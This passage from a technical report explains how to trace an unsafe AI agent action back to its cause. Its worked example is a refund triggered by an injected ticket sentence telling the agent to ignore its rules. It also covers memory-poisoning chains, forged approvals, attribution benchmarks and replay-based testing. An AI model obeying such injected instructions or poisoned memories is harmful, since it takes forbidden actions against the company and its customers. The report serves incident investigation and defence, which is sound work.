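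One of the eight attacks targeted Quivr, a chat assistant. The attacker sent a message that Quivr saved in its chat history and later retrieved in a conversation with another user. Cai and colleagues traced the two conversations separately, then joined the traces at the database table that both conversations had used. In a busy system, that table could hold thousands of messages, so an investigator would also need an identifier for the specific message.

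The refund could have happened in the same way. Suppose the ticket at e1 was harmless, but two months earlier the same customer had written that the agent should always refund them in full, and the agent had saved this as a note. A trace of the refund run would end at the note. To trace the cause further back, the investigator needs the records of memory reads and writes, and the old conversation.

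Shah and Kathrotia work through a longer chain, which starts when an agent reads a web page with an embedded instruction. The page is so long that the harness shortens the context and loses one of the user's constraints. The agent saves content from the page to memory, and a later session loads that entry and takes a forbidden action. If each transfer has its own record, an auditor can trace the action back through the memory entry to the web page. The auditor can also see that the harness dropped the constraint, a second failure that the path from page to action would not reveal.

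A memory system that merges several entries can break such a chain by keeping a claim but losing the limits that its source placed on its use. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label for each memory's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Zhang and colleagues describe a related attack, in which a forged approval passes from an untrusted document into stored history and the agent treats it as genuine in a later task. In the refund case, "the customer says a manager approved this" could become "a manager approved this". An investigator who saw only the merged note might then blame a manager who knew nothing about the refund.

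Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tried to recognise poisoned memories from the sequence of tool calls alone. In the attacks studied, an agent stores a malicious instruction and later sends information to the attacker. When the agent had to read its memory with a logged tool call, a memory read came before the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks. This is almost true by definition, because the agent couldn't send information to an address stored in memory without reading it first. Many of the runs also repeated the same scenarios, and no single planned test was large enough to show that exceptions occur in fewer than 10% of attacks.

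The pattern disappears when the framework inserts memories into the context without a tool call. In a comparison using GPT-4.1, it appeared in all 39 attacks where the agent read memory through a tool and in none of the 57 where the framework supplied the text. A company can fix this by logging the framework's retrievals as separate events.

The pattern is also common in harmless work, such as looking up a colleague's address before sending an email. In a test with 13 models, it produced false alarms in 24.7 to 57.6% of harmless sessions. If one session in a hundred were an attack, at most about one alarm in 26 would be real. Checking whether the recipient was outside the company didn't solve the problem, because in another test the check flagged all 129 legitimate external emails. Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew that advice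 in the revision.

An investigator can still use the pattern to rule memory out. If the refund log explicitly records that the agent made no memory reads, and the harness itself adds no memories to the context, a note from an earlier session can't explain the plan at e4. If the log contains a memory read, the investigator should examine the entry and where it came from, but the read alone doesn't show that the entry influenced the refund.

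## Asking a language model to name the responsible step

Backward tracing can leave an investigator with hundreds of events that might have influenced an unsafe action. A quick way to shorten the list is to give the trace to a language model and ask which step was responsible. People are slow at this task. Three experts took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, to label the 184 failed runs in Who&When, the 2025 benchmark that introduced the task.

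### Four ways to ask

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created Who&When and tried three methods on it:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names one agent and one step.
- Step by step: the model reads the log one step at a time and judges whether each step contains a mistake. The search ends at the first mistake it reports.
- Binary search: the model chooses the half of the log that contains the mistake, then half of that half, until one step is left. A log of 1,000 steps takes about ten questions.

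A fourth approach is to work out which steps depended on which before looking for the origin of the error. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods of this kind, including DeFA.

These methods can go wrong on the refund run because it contains two faults, the model's plan at e4 and the check's approval at e5. A step-by-step search would probably stop at e4 and never reach the check. A binary search would have to choose between e1–e4 and e5–e8, and would lose one fault either way. A model that reads the whole log at once could name both faults only if the prompt allows more than one answer, and Who&When's methods return a single step. A dependency graph could keep both faults, but it has the problem described in the previous section: anything in the model's context might have influenced the plan.

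### Scores on Who&When and its successors

Who&When contains failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer real-world questions. An algorithm generated 126 of these systems, and people built the other by hand. In the original tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

These figures average over tests in which the model was given the correct answer to the question and tests in which it was not. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) collected later results for each kind of system and compared them with rules that always name the same position in the log. The table also includes a test from *ReCast* (2026) of a recent general-purpose model.

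| Method | Correct step, generated systems | Correct step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-position rule | 15.9% (first step) | 12.1% (last step) |
| Best original Who&When method | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer, a small model trained for this task | 37.3 to 42.9% | 20.7% |
| RAFFLES, a reasoning-based method | 51.6% | 27.6% |
| CHIEF, another published method | Not listed | 29.3% |

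The higher AgenTracer figure is for a version that also received the correct answer to the task. Methods have improved since 2025, but even the best one names the wrong step in about seven of ten logs from the hand-built system. Those logs average 52 steps, compared with 9 for the generated systems, so they are probably closer to what an investigator would face. There are only 58 of them, and AgenTracer leads the last-step rule by five logs, a difference that Naagarajan and Streif found could be due to chance.

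Duan and colleagues tested methods on three newer collections. Their program, RecordRoute, learns from labelled failures which words and word fragments distinguish the responsible step from the others in the same run. They compared RecordRoute, which isn't a language model, with three open language models that had no training on the benchmarks.

| Collection | Failures | Best open language model | RecordRoute | Best fixed-position rule |
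|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 6,257, planted | 62.3% | 88.5% | 34.8% |
| TraceElephant | 218, natural | 23.9% | 27.1% | 8.7% |
| CatchBench, using Who&When logs | 126, natural | 19.8% | 37.5% | 15.9% |

The open models were fairly small and old, but newer models did little better on natural failures. In *ReCast*, three 2026 models working step by step scored between 11% and 29% on TraceElephant.

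TraceElephant records each agent's full inputs, which many logs omit. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark that scores diagnoses by replay, cites TraceElephant's finding that full traces and reproducible environments improve attribution. The exact context at e4 is therefore worth giving to the model as well as storing. But scores on TraceElephant are low, so the task is still hard even with a fuller trace.

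### Planted errors are easier to find

The scores on Who&When Pro are much higher because its creators planted the errors. They added an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to make it go wrong, then let the run continue. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether planting errors this way leaves clues that reveal the answer.

In the 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, the steps after the planted error contained no reasoning. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore gave the labelled answer in 310 runs. A simple word-based classifier found the right step in all 311, although it scored each step separately, without seeing the task or the rest of the run. On another agent, smolagents, where the reasoning continued after the error, the classifier was right in 95.2% of 3,276 runs.

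GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 identified the responsible step in only 56 to 59% of ALFAgent runs, but they weren't relying on where the reasoning stopped. Adding plausible reasoning after the error lowered accuracy by at most 9 percentage points for the two models tested. Specialist models trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100% at first, then lost between 31 and 99 points after the same change. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence for trusting a specialist model.

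Xu and Gao couldn't determine whether their classifier had learned traces left by planting the errors or whether the mistakes were plain from the text of the faulty steps. Either way, it could find those steps without comparing them with the rest of the run, a comparison that an investigator needs a model to make. RecordRoute's results suggest the same. It still found 86.8% of the Who&When Pro errors after its developers masked the content words. On agent frameworks it hadn't trained on, it found 49.0%, about the same as always naming the last step.

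The ranking of methods can reverse between planted errors and natural failures. On AFTraj, another benchmark, a classifier that saw only the current step beat GPT-4.1 on 108 planted errors, by 65.7% to 48.1%. On 55 natural failures, GPT-4.1 won by 54.5% to 20.0%. The tasks may explain part of this difference, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural ones came from other kinds of work. For a real incident, a general-purpose model with no training for this task still seems the safer choice.

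### What the last-step shortcut reveals about the labels

A model's score can also depend on how people chose the correct answers. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents on τ-bench that failed without any error message. If an agent had changed the database in a way that made the right result unreachable, they labelled the earliest such change as the decisive step. Most agents had instead stopped early and handed the customer to a human. No single step had ruined the task in those runs, so by convention they labelled the point where the agent gave up, usually the last step.

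In three groups of τ-bench runs that Naagarajan and Streif generated, a rule that always named the last step was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of failures. GPT-4o, which read the runs, did worse than the rule in all three groups. The rule was right in 15% and 41% of failures in two other groups of their runs, and in 12% of failures in Who&When's hand-built system. Canale and Soulis cite the 67–96% range as a result on existing benchmarks, but it comes only from the τ-bench runs.

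They then checked how many failures had a decisive step. They replayed each failed run up to each point and tested whether the correct actions could still produce the right database. Only 66 of 596 failures had a point where the answer changed from yes to no. On 38 failures with such a point, the best fixed-position rule was right 44.2% of the time and random guessing 42.5%. Random guessing did so well because the runs were short. The sample is too small to rank methods, but it shows that the shortcut came from the labelling convention, not from how agents fail.

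To correct for this, Naagarajan and Streif subtract the accuracy of the best fixed-position rule:

L = Acc − A_pos

Here Acc is a method's accuracy, A_pos is the rule's accuracy on the same runs, and L is the gain from reading the log. On the hand-built Who&When system, L is 15.5 percentage points for RAFFLES and −3.4 for the best original method. Six of the ten published Who&When results checked, including both RAFFLES results, were clearly better than the rule.

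The correction removes the advantage of guessing by position, but it doesn't settle which step counts as decisive. Naagarajan and Streif asked another model, Mistral-Small-24B, to find the decisive steps in two of their groups, then told it that giving up counted as the decisive step. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% in one group and from 5% to 31% in the other, so much of its apparent failure came from interpreting the question differently.

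Who&When's definition is different again. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. Step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

and if several steps qualify, the earliest one is the answer. The experts applied this definition by reading the logs, not by rerunning the systems, and each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. Multiple errors are common. In TRAIL, a benchmark of 143 agent traces, 81% of the traces contain more than one annotated error, with an average of four.

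These conventions give different answers for the refund run:

| Convention | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who&When: the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure | e4, the plan |
| Naagarajan and Streif's replay check: the earliest change that puts the right result out of reach | e6, the refund call |
| Always name the last step | e8, the email |

None of them names the ticket at e1 or the check at e5. Some labelling rules explicitly exclude such answers. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which examines failures of search agents, requires the critical step to be a message from the agent, not a user message or a tool's output. If the decisive evidence is in a tool's output, the label goes to the agent message that requested or misused that output. This rule makes sense for judging an agent's decisions, but it prevents an investigator from naming the injected sentence or the 500-euro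 limit.

The instructions can also bias the answer towards a particular part of the run. With the prompt in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the model is instructed to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates, which for the refund would favour e4 over e6. If an investigator used this prompt with three models and all three named e4, their agreement might come from the instruction as much as from the evidence.

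### Attributing unsafe actions

An unsafe action can happen in a run that completed its task. The refund agent answered the ticket and sent a polite email, so it would be wrong to ask why the task failed. The cause may also be something the agent read, such as a poisoned memory. Who&When's methods sometimes wrongly attributed such cases to the model.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for tracing an agent's action to the component that caused it. It contains more than 1,300 traces from two agent-security benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent3Sigma, and covers unsafe actions, safety refusals and ordinary actions. Each trace is a sequence of components such as system instructions, user messages, retrieved memories, tool interactions and the model's responses. For each action, the answer key lists one earlier component as the root cause.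 For some unsafe actions, it also lists a chain of further components that passed on the attack or carried it out. A language model helped with the annotations, and people checked them.

A method has to rank all the components that came before the action. Chen and colleagues tried two methods. One estimates how much each component contributes as the trace builds up. The other, called leave-one-out, removes one component at a time and measures the effect. Performance varied substantially across settings, including by whether the cause was close to the action or much earlier in the trace.

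Under this scheme, the ticket at e1 could be the correct answer for the refund. But the answer key allows only one root cause, so it could list either the ticket or the check's wrong limit, but not both. It also treats a tool call and its result as a single component, so an investigator would have to separate them again to tell whether the fault lay in the request or in what the tool returned.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, address the problem of several causes by asking narrower questions. Their benchmark, A3Bench, has 1,396 questions about actions in traces from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The questions are of four kinds. Applied to the refund call at e6, they might look like this:

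| Kind of question | Question about the refund | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | Which decision permitted a refund of this size? | e5, the check's approval |
| Parameter origin | Where did the 480 euros come from? | e3, the order details |
| Failure spread | Which earlier mistake did the call carry out? | e4, the plan |
| Unsafe behaviour | What introduced the forbidden request? | e1, the ticket |

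All four answers can be correct at once, but a model asked "which step was responsible?" has to choose between them. Narrow questions may also be easier to label consistently. Two reviewers who checked A3Bench's answers agreed on 97.2% of the questions they both examined.

Liu and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't need access to the model that acted. It uses small open models and works as follows:

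1. A program writes an alternative to the real action that leaves out the part in question. For the parameter question, the alternative would go ahead without committing to 480 euros.
2. A small model reads the trace and gets the real action and the alternative as options A and B. The program measures how strongly the model favours the real action, then swaps the labels and repeats the measurement.
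3. The program calculates how sensitive this preference is to each token (a word or part of a word) in the trace.
4. It gives more weight to tokens whose meaning is close to the question, using w = a · exp(R/T). Here a is the sensitivity, R is the similarity to the question, and T controls how much the similarity matters.
5. It combines the scores of the tokens in each step and ranks the steps.

Three small models each rank the steps. If they agree on the top step, that step is the answer. Otherwise, a language model chooses from the steps that at least one small model ranked in its top three.

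On 1,041 test questions about actions by GPT-4.1, this method found the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best of the leading commercial models tested. These scores combine all four kinds of question, so accuracy on unsafe behaviour alone could be higher or lower. They are still encouraging compared with the results on natural failures in TraceElephant, but the data differ too much to conclude that the narrower questions raised accuracy.

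The small models also gave useful shortlists. Used alone, each ranked the correct source first for 38 to 57% of the questions and in the top five for 81 to 87%. Leave-one-out with the same small models ranked the correct source first for 32 to 45%.

Liu and colleagues say their method traces the basis of an action in the visible history, not what caused it inside the acting model. The small models didn't make the refund decision, so if they all selected the ticket, that would be a good reason to test the ticket, but it wouldn't show that the refund depended on the injected sentence.

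### Getting a testable answer for the refund

A model might answer that "the agent was manipulated by the ticket and failed to follow company policy". This is plausible, but it gives the investigator nothing to change in a replay. A testable answer names something specific to change and predicts what will happen. For the two main suspects, it could look like this:

| Part of the answer | Ticket | Refund check |
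|---|---|---|
| Event | e1 | e5 |
| Suspected item | The sentence telling the agent to ignore its rules and refund in full | The 500-euro limit |
| Evidence in the log | The plan at e4 does what the sentence asks | Company policy sets the limit at 50 euros |
| Change to test | Remove the sentence and keep the rest of the complaint | Set the limit to 50 euros |
| Where to restart | e2, the first decision made with the ticket in context | e5 |
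| Predicted result | The model rarely plans a full refund | The check refuses 480 euros |
| Result that would count against it | The model plans full refunds as often as before | The refund still goes out |

The prediction about the ticket includes the word "rarely" because the model draws its actions at random, so one changed run would be weak evidence. A program can check that each event exists and that any quoted text matches the log. It should also compare the quotes with the outside ledger, because models often miss alterations to a log.

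The investigator should ask for several suspects and let the model answer that no single step was decisive. A shortlist can still miss the cause. Of the three open models on CatchBench, the best at this included the labelled step in its top three for only 53% of failures. The investigator should therefore add any other component that could have produced or prevented the action. The refund case has only five such components, so a language model may add little. It would help more with a run of a thousand events, where nobody could test every one.

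Once there is a change to test for each step that could plausibly have caused the refund, the company should replay the run to test those changes instead of asking more models. More opinions could change the order of the tests, but they can't replace them. If the company can't replay the run, the steps the models named remain unconfirmed, however many models agree. It can still correct the refund limit immediately, because its policy requires a 50-euro limit whatever caused this refund, but it should keep a copy of the old setting for any later replay.

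## Replaying the recorded run faithfully

The investigator now has two changes to test: removing the injected sentence from the ticket, and lowering the refund limit to 50 euros. Before making either change, they need to know whether replaying the run unchanged gives roughly the original outcome. If it doesn't, a different outcome after a change might come from the replay rather than the change.

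### Three kinds of replay

"Replay" can mean three different procedures:

| Procedure | What runs | What it can show about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing a diagnosis | Only the program that analyses the log | Whether someone else would reach the same diagnosis from the same events |
| Stored-reply replay | The harness, which receives recorded replies instead of calling the model and the tools | Whether the harness builds the same context and the check approves 480 euros again |
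| Live replay | The harness and the model, from a restored state | How often the model plans a full refund again |

AgentTriage's diagnoses are reproducible only in the sense of the first row. *NovaFabric*, the proposal for sealed run records, has a similar "forensic" mode that reconstructs the timeline without executing anything, so it can't repeat any harm.

A stored-reply replay runs real code, so it can expose a fault in the harness or the check. For example, it could show that a check with a limit of 50 euros refuses the recorded plan. But it can't show what the agent would have done after the refusal, because the next stored reply is still the refund call. A live model might have apologised to the customer, or paid the 480 euros in ten refunds of 48. The stored plan at e4 is a full refund whatever the ticket contains, so removing the injected sentence would make no difference, and only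 live replay can test what caused the refund.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe a way to start a live replay from a chosen step:

1. Restart the harness with the original task and settings.
2. Compare each model or tool request with the recorded one. If they match, return the recorded reply. If they don't, stop.
3. At the chosen step, connect the live model and tools.

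To replay the refund from e4, the harness would receive the recorded lookup request and order details, and the live model would then make a new plan.

### Why a live model varies

Luan and colleagues measured how often replays reproduced the original failure in 536 failed runs by three multi-agent frameworks. They set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the most probable next token. Even so, restarting the whole task reproduced the failure in only 68.0% of attempts, and only 41.4% of the failures recurred in all three attempts. Starting from the recorded steps raised these figures to 80.8% and 52.4%. The gain in the per-attempt rate grew with the number of recorded steps reused, from 9.8 percentage points with two or three steps to 25.7 with nine or more.

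A language model judged whether each failure was the same as the original, and it sometimes missed a reproduction, so the true reproduction rates may be slightly higher. The tools also caused some of the variation. In one case, Wikipedia responded normally during the original run but returned an error for too many requests during the replay.

The model's own output varies partly because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, but 101 if the two small numbers are added first. If two next tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may change too.

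The order changes because a server processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects how it splits up the sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request is in. Willison (2025) quotes a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that names varying server load, and therefore batch size, as the primary reason. The refund agent could have planned something else if the provider's other customers had sent fewer requests.

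Servers can also reuse earlier calculations when a new request starts with the same text as an old one. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) identifies this reuse as another source of variation, even for requests sent one at a time.

Thinking Machines Lab also published calculation routines that give the same result for any batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the routines produced 1,000 identical outputs from a small open model but cut the number of requests the server could handle by about 61.5%. With a later version, the drop was about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why people use deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification. An investigator needs only a few dozen replays and could accept the slowdown, but would have to run the model on their own server.

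Even then, a replay can give the same answer every time and still differ from the original run. If the refund agent ran at temperature 0 on an ordinary shared server, a deterministic replay might plan a full refund in all 20 runs or in none. Either result would hide that the agent could have chosen differently in the original run.

Companies that use a hosted model have less control over replay. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly, but notes that some leading hosted models may not accept a temperature setting. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a seed doesn't guarantee the same output, and recommends recording both the requested settings and those sent to the provider.

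If the provider has retired the model, nobody can replay the original decision. Running the ticket through the model's successor would show whether the company is still at risk, but not why the old model planned the refund. *NovaFabric* has a separate mode for comparing models like this. Its "exact" mode does not run if the recorded data or software is unavailable, which is safer than substituting something else without telling the investigator.

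### Measuring the share of decisions reproduced

Shah's tool reports an action-match rate instead of assuming that a replay is faithful. For the k-th decision, this is

mₖ = (replays from sₖ in which the model chooses aₖ again) / (all replays from sₖ)

where sₖ is the recorded state and aₖ the recorded action. Suppose the investigator replays each of the refund agent's four decisions 20 times, each from its own recorded state:

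| Decision | Matches in 20 replays | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| e2, ask for the order details | 20 | 100% |
| e4, plan a full refund | 14 | 70% |
| e6, call the refund tool | 20 | 100% |
| e8, send the confirmation email | 20 | 100% |
| All four | 74 of 80 | 92.5% |

The plan is the most important decision and the only unstable one. It matches only 70% of the time, yet the average across all decisions is 92.5%. Routine decisions raise the average. The call at e6, for example, is easy to reproduce because the plan and the approval are already in the context. If the run had 36 more decisions that always matched, the average would be above 99%, even though the plan would be no more stable.

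A replay that starts at e2 and runs to the end would therefore reproduce all four decisions in about 70% of attempts (1 × 0.7 × 1 × 1). The incident report should give the rate for each decision and the number of replays. With 20 replays, 14 matches are compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 85%, and even 20 matches are compatible with a true rate of 84%.

The investigator should decide what counts as a match before running any replays. A replayed refund call should have the same tool, order and amount as the original. For the email, requiring identical wording would produce almost no matches, so the recipient and the stated amount are a better test.

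A match rate of 70% at e4 may mean that the model's actions varied just as much on the day of the incident, or that the provider has changed something since. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes exact replay, in which every continuation is identical, from replay that reproduces only the distribution of outcomes. When a model draws its actions at random, the investigator can usually hope only for the second kind, so a match rate below 100% doesn't mean that the replay is bad.

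A company could tell the two explanations apart by replaying a sample of ordinary decisions soon after they happen, storing the match rates, and repeating the same replays after an incident. If the rates have dropped, the conditions have probably changed. If they haven't, the 14 out of 20 at e4 is a reasonable estimate of how often the original model would have planned the refund, and a usable baseline for testing a change.

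### Tools with real effects

A replay of the refund must not pay the customer another 480 euros. The default "mocked" mode in *NovaFabric* substitutes stored replies only for model calls, so tool calls can still reach real systems. In its evaluation, none of the ten test replays made a live model call, but only two finished within the 300-second limit. The other eight stalled while trying to reach real machines over the network.

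The software's replay record also listed those tool calls as served from storage, although none were. An investigator who relied on the record would have believed that the replay had not contacted outside systems. The developer has since corrected this error.

As a separate safeguard, *NovaFabric* sorts tools into six classes, from "none" to "unknown", by what they can change, and substitutes a dry run for any tool above the permitted level. This would stop the second refund if the company had classified the refund tool correctly.

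Payment services' protection against duplicate payments may not work for agents. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends 500 dollars with a unique reference number and then crashes. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent tries again. An ordinary program would resend the same reference number, which the bank would recognise, but the model generates a new one, so the bank pays twice.

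When Zheng and colleagues tested an agent with simulated services, all 10 restored runs made a duplicate payment, compared with none of the 10 runs without a restoration. A restored agent could also reuse a single-use approval for a different action. This worked in both attempts when the service checked only the approval's signature, but failed when the service kept a list of used approvals. The researchers tested only one agent and one model, but they also found reports of repeated tool calls or similar problems in 12 agent frameworks.

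One proposal is to record every irreversible call and compare it with any call the agent makes after a restoration. If the two have the same purpose, the agent gets the recorded reply and the new call is not executed. If the amount or recipient differs, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. This design has not been built yet, and the language model that would compare the calls could make mistakes.

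A simpler option is to replay the run with a simulated refund tool and no real payment credentials. The tool records the attempt to refund 480 euros, which is all the investigator needs to know.

A simulated tool needs more than a list of recorded replies, though, because the agent may make a different request during the replay, as *Replayable Financial Agents* points out. If the live model asks for the customer's earlier refunds and the original agent never did, the log contains no reply to return. The investigator could stop the replay and report the request as unmatched, or answer it from a copy of the company's database as it stood before the refund. The current database would show the order as already refunded, which might be enough to stop the model from refunding it. For the same reason, the investigator has to reset the simulated database after each replay.

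### Checking the restored state

Canale and Soulis restore a run by executing every recorded action again, and check that each result matches the recorded one byte for byte before they change anything. This works in their simulated online shop because its tools always return the same result for the same state and request. They also discarded runs with unstable outcomes, keeping only 103 of 143, which isn't an option for an investigator whose incident replays badly.

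Restored copies of a run can agree with one another and still differ from the original, so checking a replay requires comparing it with the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots hadn't saved the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original run. The final grade was the same in every condition, so comparing only the outcomes would have missed the problem.

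A replay check can also be too strict if it compares printed output. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the original run's printed output, database changes and test verdict. Resetting the random number generator before every step raised this to 68. But most of that difference came from the expiry times of login tokens, which appeared in the printed output. When Liu and Lu compared only the database and the verdict, the difference between the two methods fell from 26 runs to 4.

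Two replays can also pass all these checks and still behave differently afterwards. In one case, repeated logins produced different tokens in one replay and the same token every time in the other. Liu and Lu then logged out and tried to change a playlist with the first token. Logging out had cancelled that token in only one replay, so the request failed there and succeeded in the other. They chose this case because it was informative, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

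For the refund, the most important state to restore is the model's input at e4, which the investigator can compare directly with the log. The investigator also needs to restore the order database, the check's limit and any list of used approvals to what they were before the incident.

### Replaying from a false log

These checks compare the replay with the log, so they can't detect a log that was false from the start. Suppose again that the harness removed the injected sentence from the logged ticket and the logged context at e4. A stored-reply replay would reproduce the refund every time, because the plan is in the log. In a live replay, the model would see an ordinary complaint and might plan and pay a full refund in 1 of 20 trials.

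The investigator might conclude that the ticket was innocent and the model made a rare mistake. This would be wrong, because the replay never included the sentence that caused the refund. The failure to reproduce the refund is a warning that the log may lack a cause. This conclusion comes from reasoning about the constructed case, and its numbers are invented. There are also two other possible explanations, and the investigator can check all three:

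| Explanation for 1 refund in 20 trials | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The log lacks a cause | Compare the logged ticket and context with the outside ledger or the customer's copy, then replay with any missing text restored |
| The refund was a rare choice by the model | Count the full refunds that followed similar complaints |
| The model or its servers have changed | Replay ordinary decisions from the same period and compare their match rates with earlier ones |

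Chance is harder to dismiss as an explanation than it seems, because an investigation starts only after something has gone wrong, and an agent that handles thousands of tickets will occasionally do something unusual. But if the agent gave full refunds in 5% of such cases, 1,000 similar complaints should have led to about 50 full refunds. If the payment provider's records show only this one, chance is a poor explanation.

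Suppose the investigator then finds the missing sentence in the outside ledger, and replaying the run with the full ticket produces the refund in 14 of 20 trials. The investigator would have good evidence that the log was missing something important. Without a ledger or a copy of the ticket, they could report only that the logged context rarely leads to the refund and that they don't know why.

A successful replay shows that the logged text can lead to the unsafe action, but it doesn't prove that the model received that text in the original run. If the harness had logged "A manager has approved a full refund" in place of the injected sentence, the model might issue the refund in most trials, and the replay would seem to confirm an approval that never happened.

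## Changing one step and replaying the rest

To find out what caused the refund, the investigator has to change one step, let the agent continue from there, and see how often it still issues the refund.

Counting past incidents can't replace replaying a run with one step changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 24,000 runs from ActBench, an agent-safety benchmark, to see where the harmful instructions came from. Among the successful attacks they could label, 84.9% arrived in a response from an outside service, but 84.6% of the labelled test tasks had placed the instruction there, so the first figure doesn't show that those responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack, the odds ratio between service responses and local files was 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), which is no clear difference. A refund company could similarly blame tickets for most incidents when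 tickets are most of what its agent reads.

### Five ways to change a run

In Shah's notation, the model is in state sₖ at step k, chooses action aₖ and gets the result oₖ. Shah defines five interventions on these parts. After each intervention, the model makes every later decision again.

| Intervention | What changes at step k | Example in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | Nothing, but the same model chooses again from the same state | The model makes a new plan at e4 |
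| Force an action | The investigator chooses aₖ | At e4, the plan is to pass the ticket to a manager |
| Replace an observation | The investigator chooses oₖ | The check's answer at e5 is "refused" |
| Edit the context | The text in sₖ | The ticket no longer contains the injected sentence |
| Swap the model | The model, from step k onwards | A different model handles the ticket from e2 |

Other tools focus on one or two of these. *AgentCheck* (2026) sits between an agent and its tools and replaces observations, sometimes with faults that imitate attacks. *DoVer* (2025) tests a suspected step by editing the plan or message there and resuming the run.

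One replay proves little, so the investigator repeats each intervention and counts how many replays end badly. This requires a fixed rule for what counts as bad, such as refunds for the order totaling more than 50 euros. Using the total would also catch an agent that paid 480 euros in ten parts. Shah prefers rules to a language-model judge because the judge would add its own errors.

### Which decision led to the refund

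The investigator starts by redrawing each of the model's four decisions 20 times. Everything before the redrawn decision stays as recorded. The effect of redrawing step k is

Δₖ = 1 − rₖ

where rₖ is the share of replays that end in the refund, and the 1 stands for the recorded run, in which the refund happened. Suppose these are the results:

| Decision redrawn | Refunds in 20 replays | 95% interval for the refund rate | Effect |
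|---|---|---|---|
| e2, ask for the order details | 13 | 43 to 82% | 35 points |
| e4, plan a full refund | 14 | 48 to 85% | 30 points |
| e6, call the refund tool | 20 | 84 to 100% | 0 points |
| e8, send the confirmation email | 20 | 84 to 100% | 0 points |

The order lookup at e2 had nothing to do with the decision to refund, even though e2 has the largest measured effect. The model asked for the same details in all 20 replays. The refund rate fell because a replay that starts at e2 also resamples e4. The model plans a full refund only about 70% of the time, so replaying from any earlier decision will also give a refund rate of about 70%, and the difference between 13 and 14 is chance.

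Shah picks the latest step whose effect differs from zero by more than chance would explain. This is the last point at which choosing again can still prevent the bad outcome. In the refund run, it is e4. The Wilson interval for e4, a standard 95% interval for a proportion, ends well short of 100%, while redrawing e6 never prevented the refund.

The rule doesn't account for the size of an effect, so the step it selects can depend on the number of replays. Suppose redrawing e6 would prevent the refund once in a hundred times. Twenty replays would most likely show no effect, and the rule would select e4, while two thousand would almost certainly show one, and the rule would select e6 even though nearly all the influence was still at e4. An investigator can avoid this by setting a minimum effect in advance, such as 10 percentage points, and reporting the whole table rather than only the selected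 step.

### Which component led to the plan

The investigator can find a step by redrawing, but finding the component behind it requires changing something that a component contributed. The injected sentence is the obvious candidate, so the investigator deletes it from the context at e4, keeps the rest of the complaint, the order details and the company's rules, and lets the model plan again. Suppose the refund now happens in 1 of 20 replays.

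The right comparison is a placebo replay, which starts from the same step with nothing changed. The investigator already has 20 of these from redrawing e4, and 14 ended in a refund. The effect of the text is therefore

14/20 − 1/20 = 0.70 − 0.05 = 65 percentage points

with a 95% interval of roughly 36 to 81 points. A comparison with the recorded run would have given 95 points, but 30 of those come from the model's own variation.

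The result also depends on where the replay starts. If it starts at e4, the order lookup stays fixed, so the test measures only the sentence's direct influence on the plan. If the sentence could also have changed what the agent looked up, the investigator should delete it before e2 and compare the result with the placebo from e2, which was 13 of 20. Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the same distinction and warn that a corrected history can conflict with external state that the original error has already changed. For example, the agent may read a clean ticket but find the order already refunded, a combination that never occurred.

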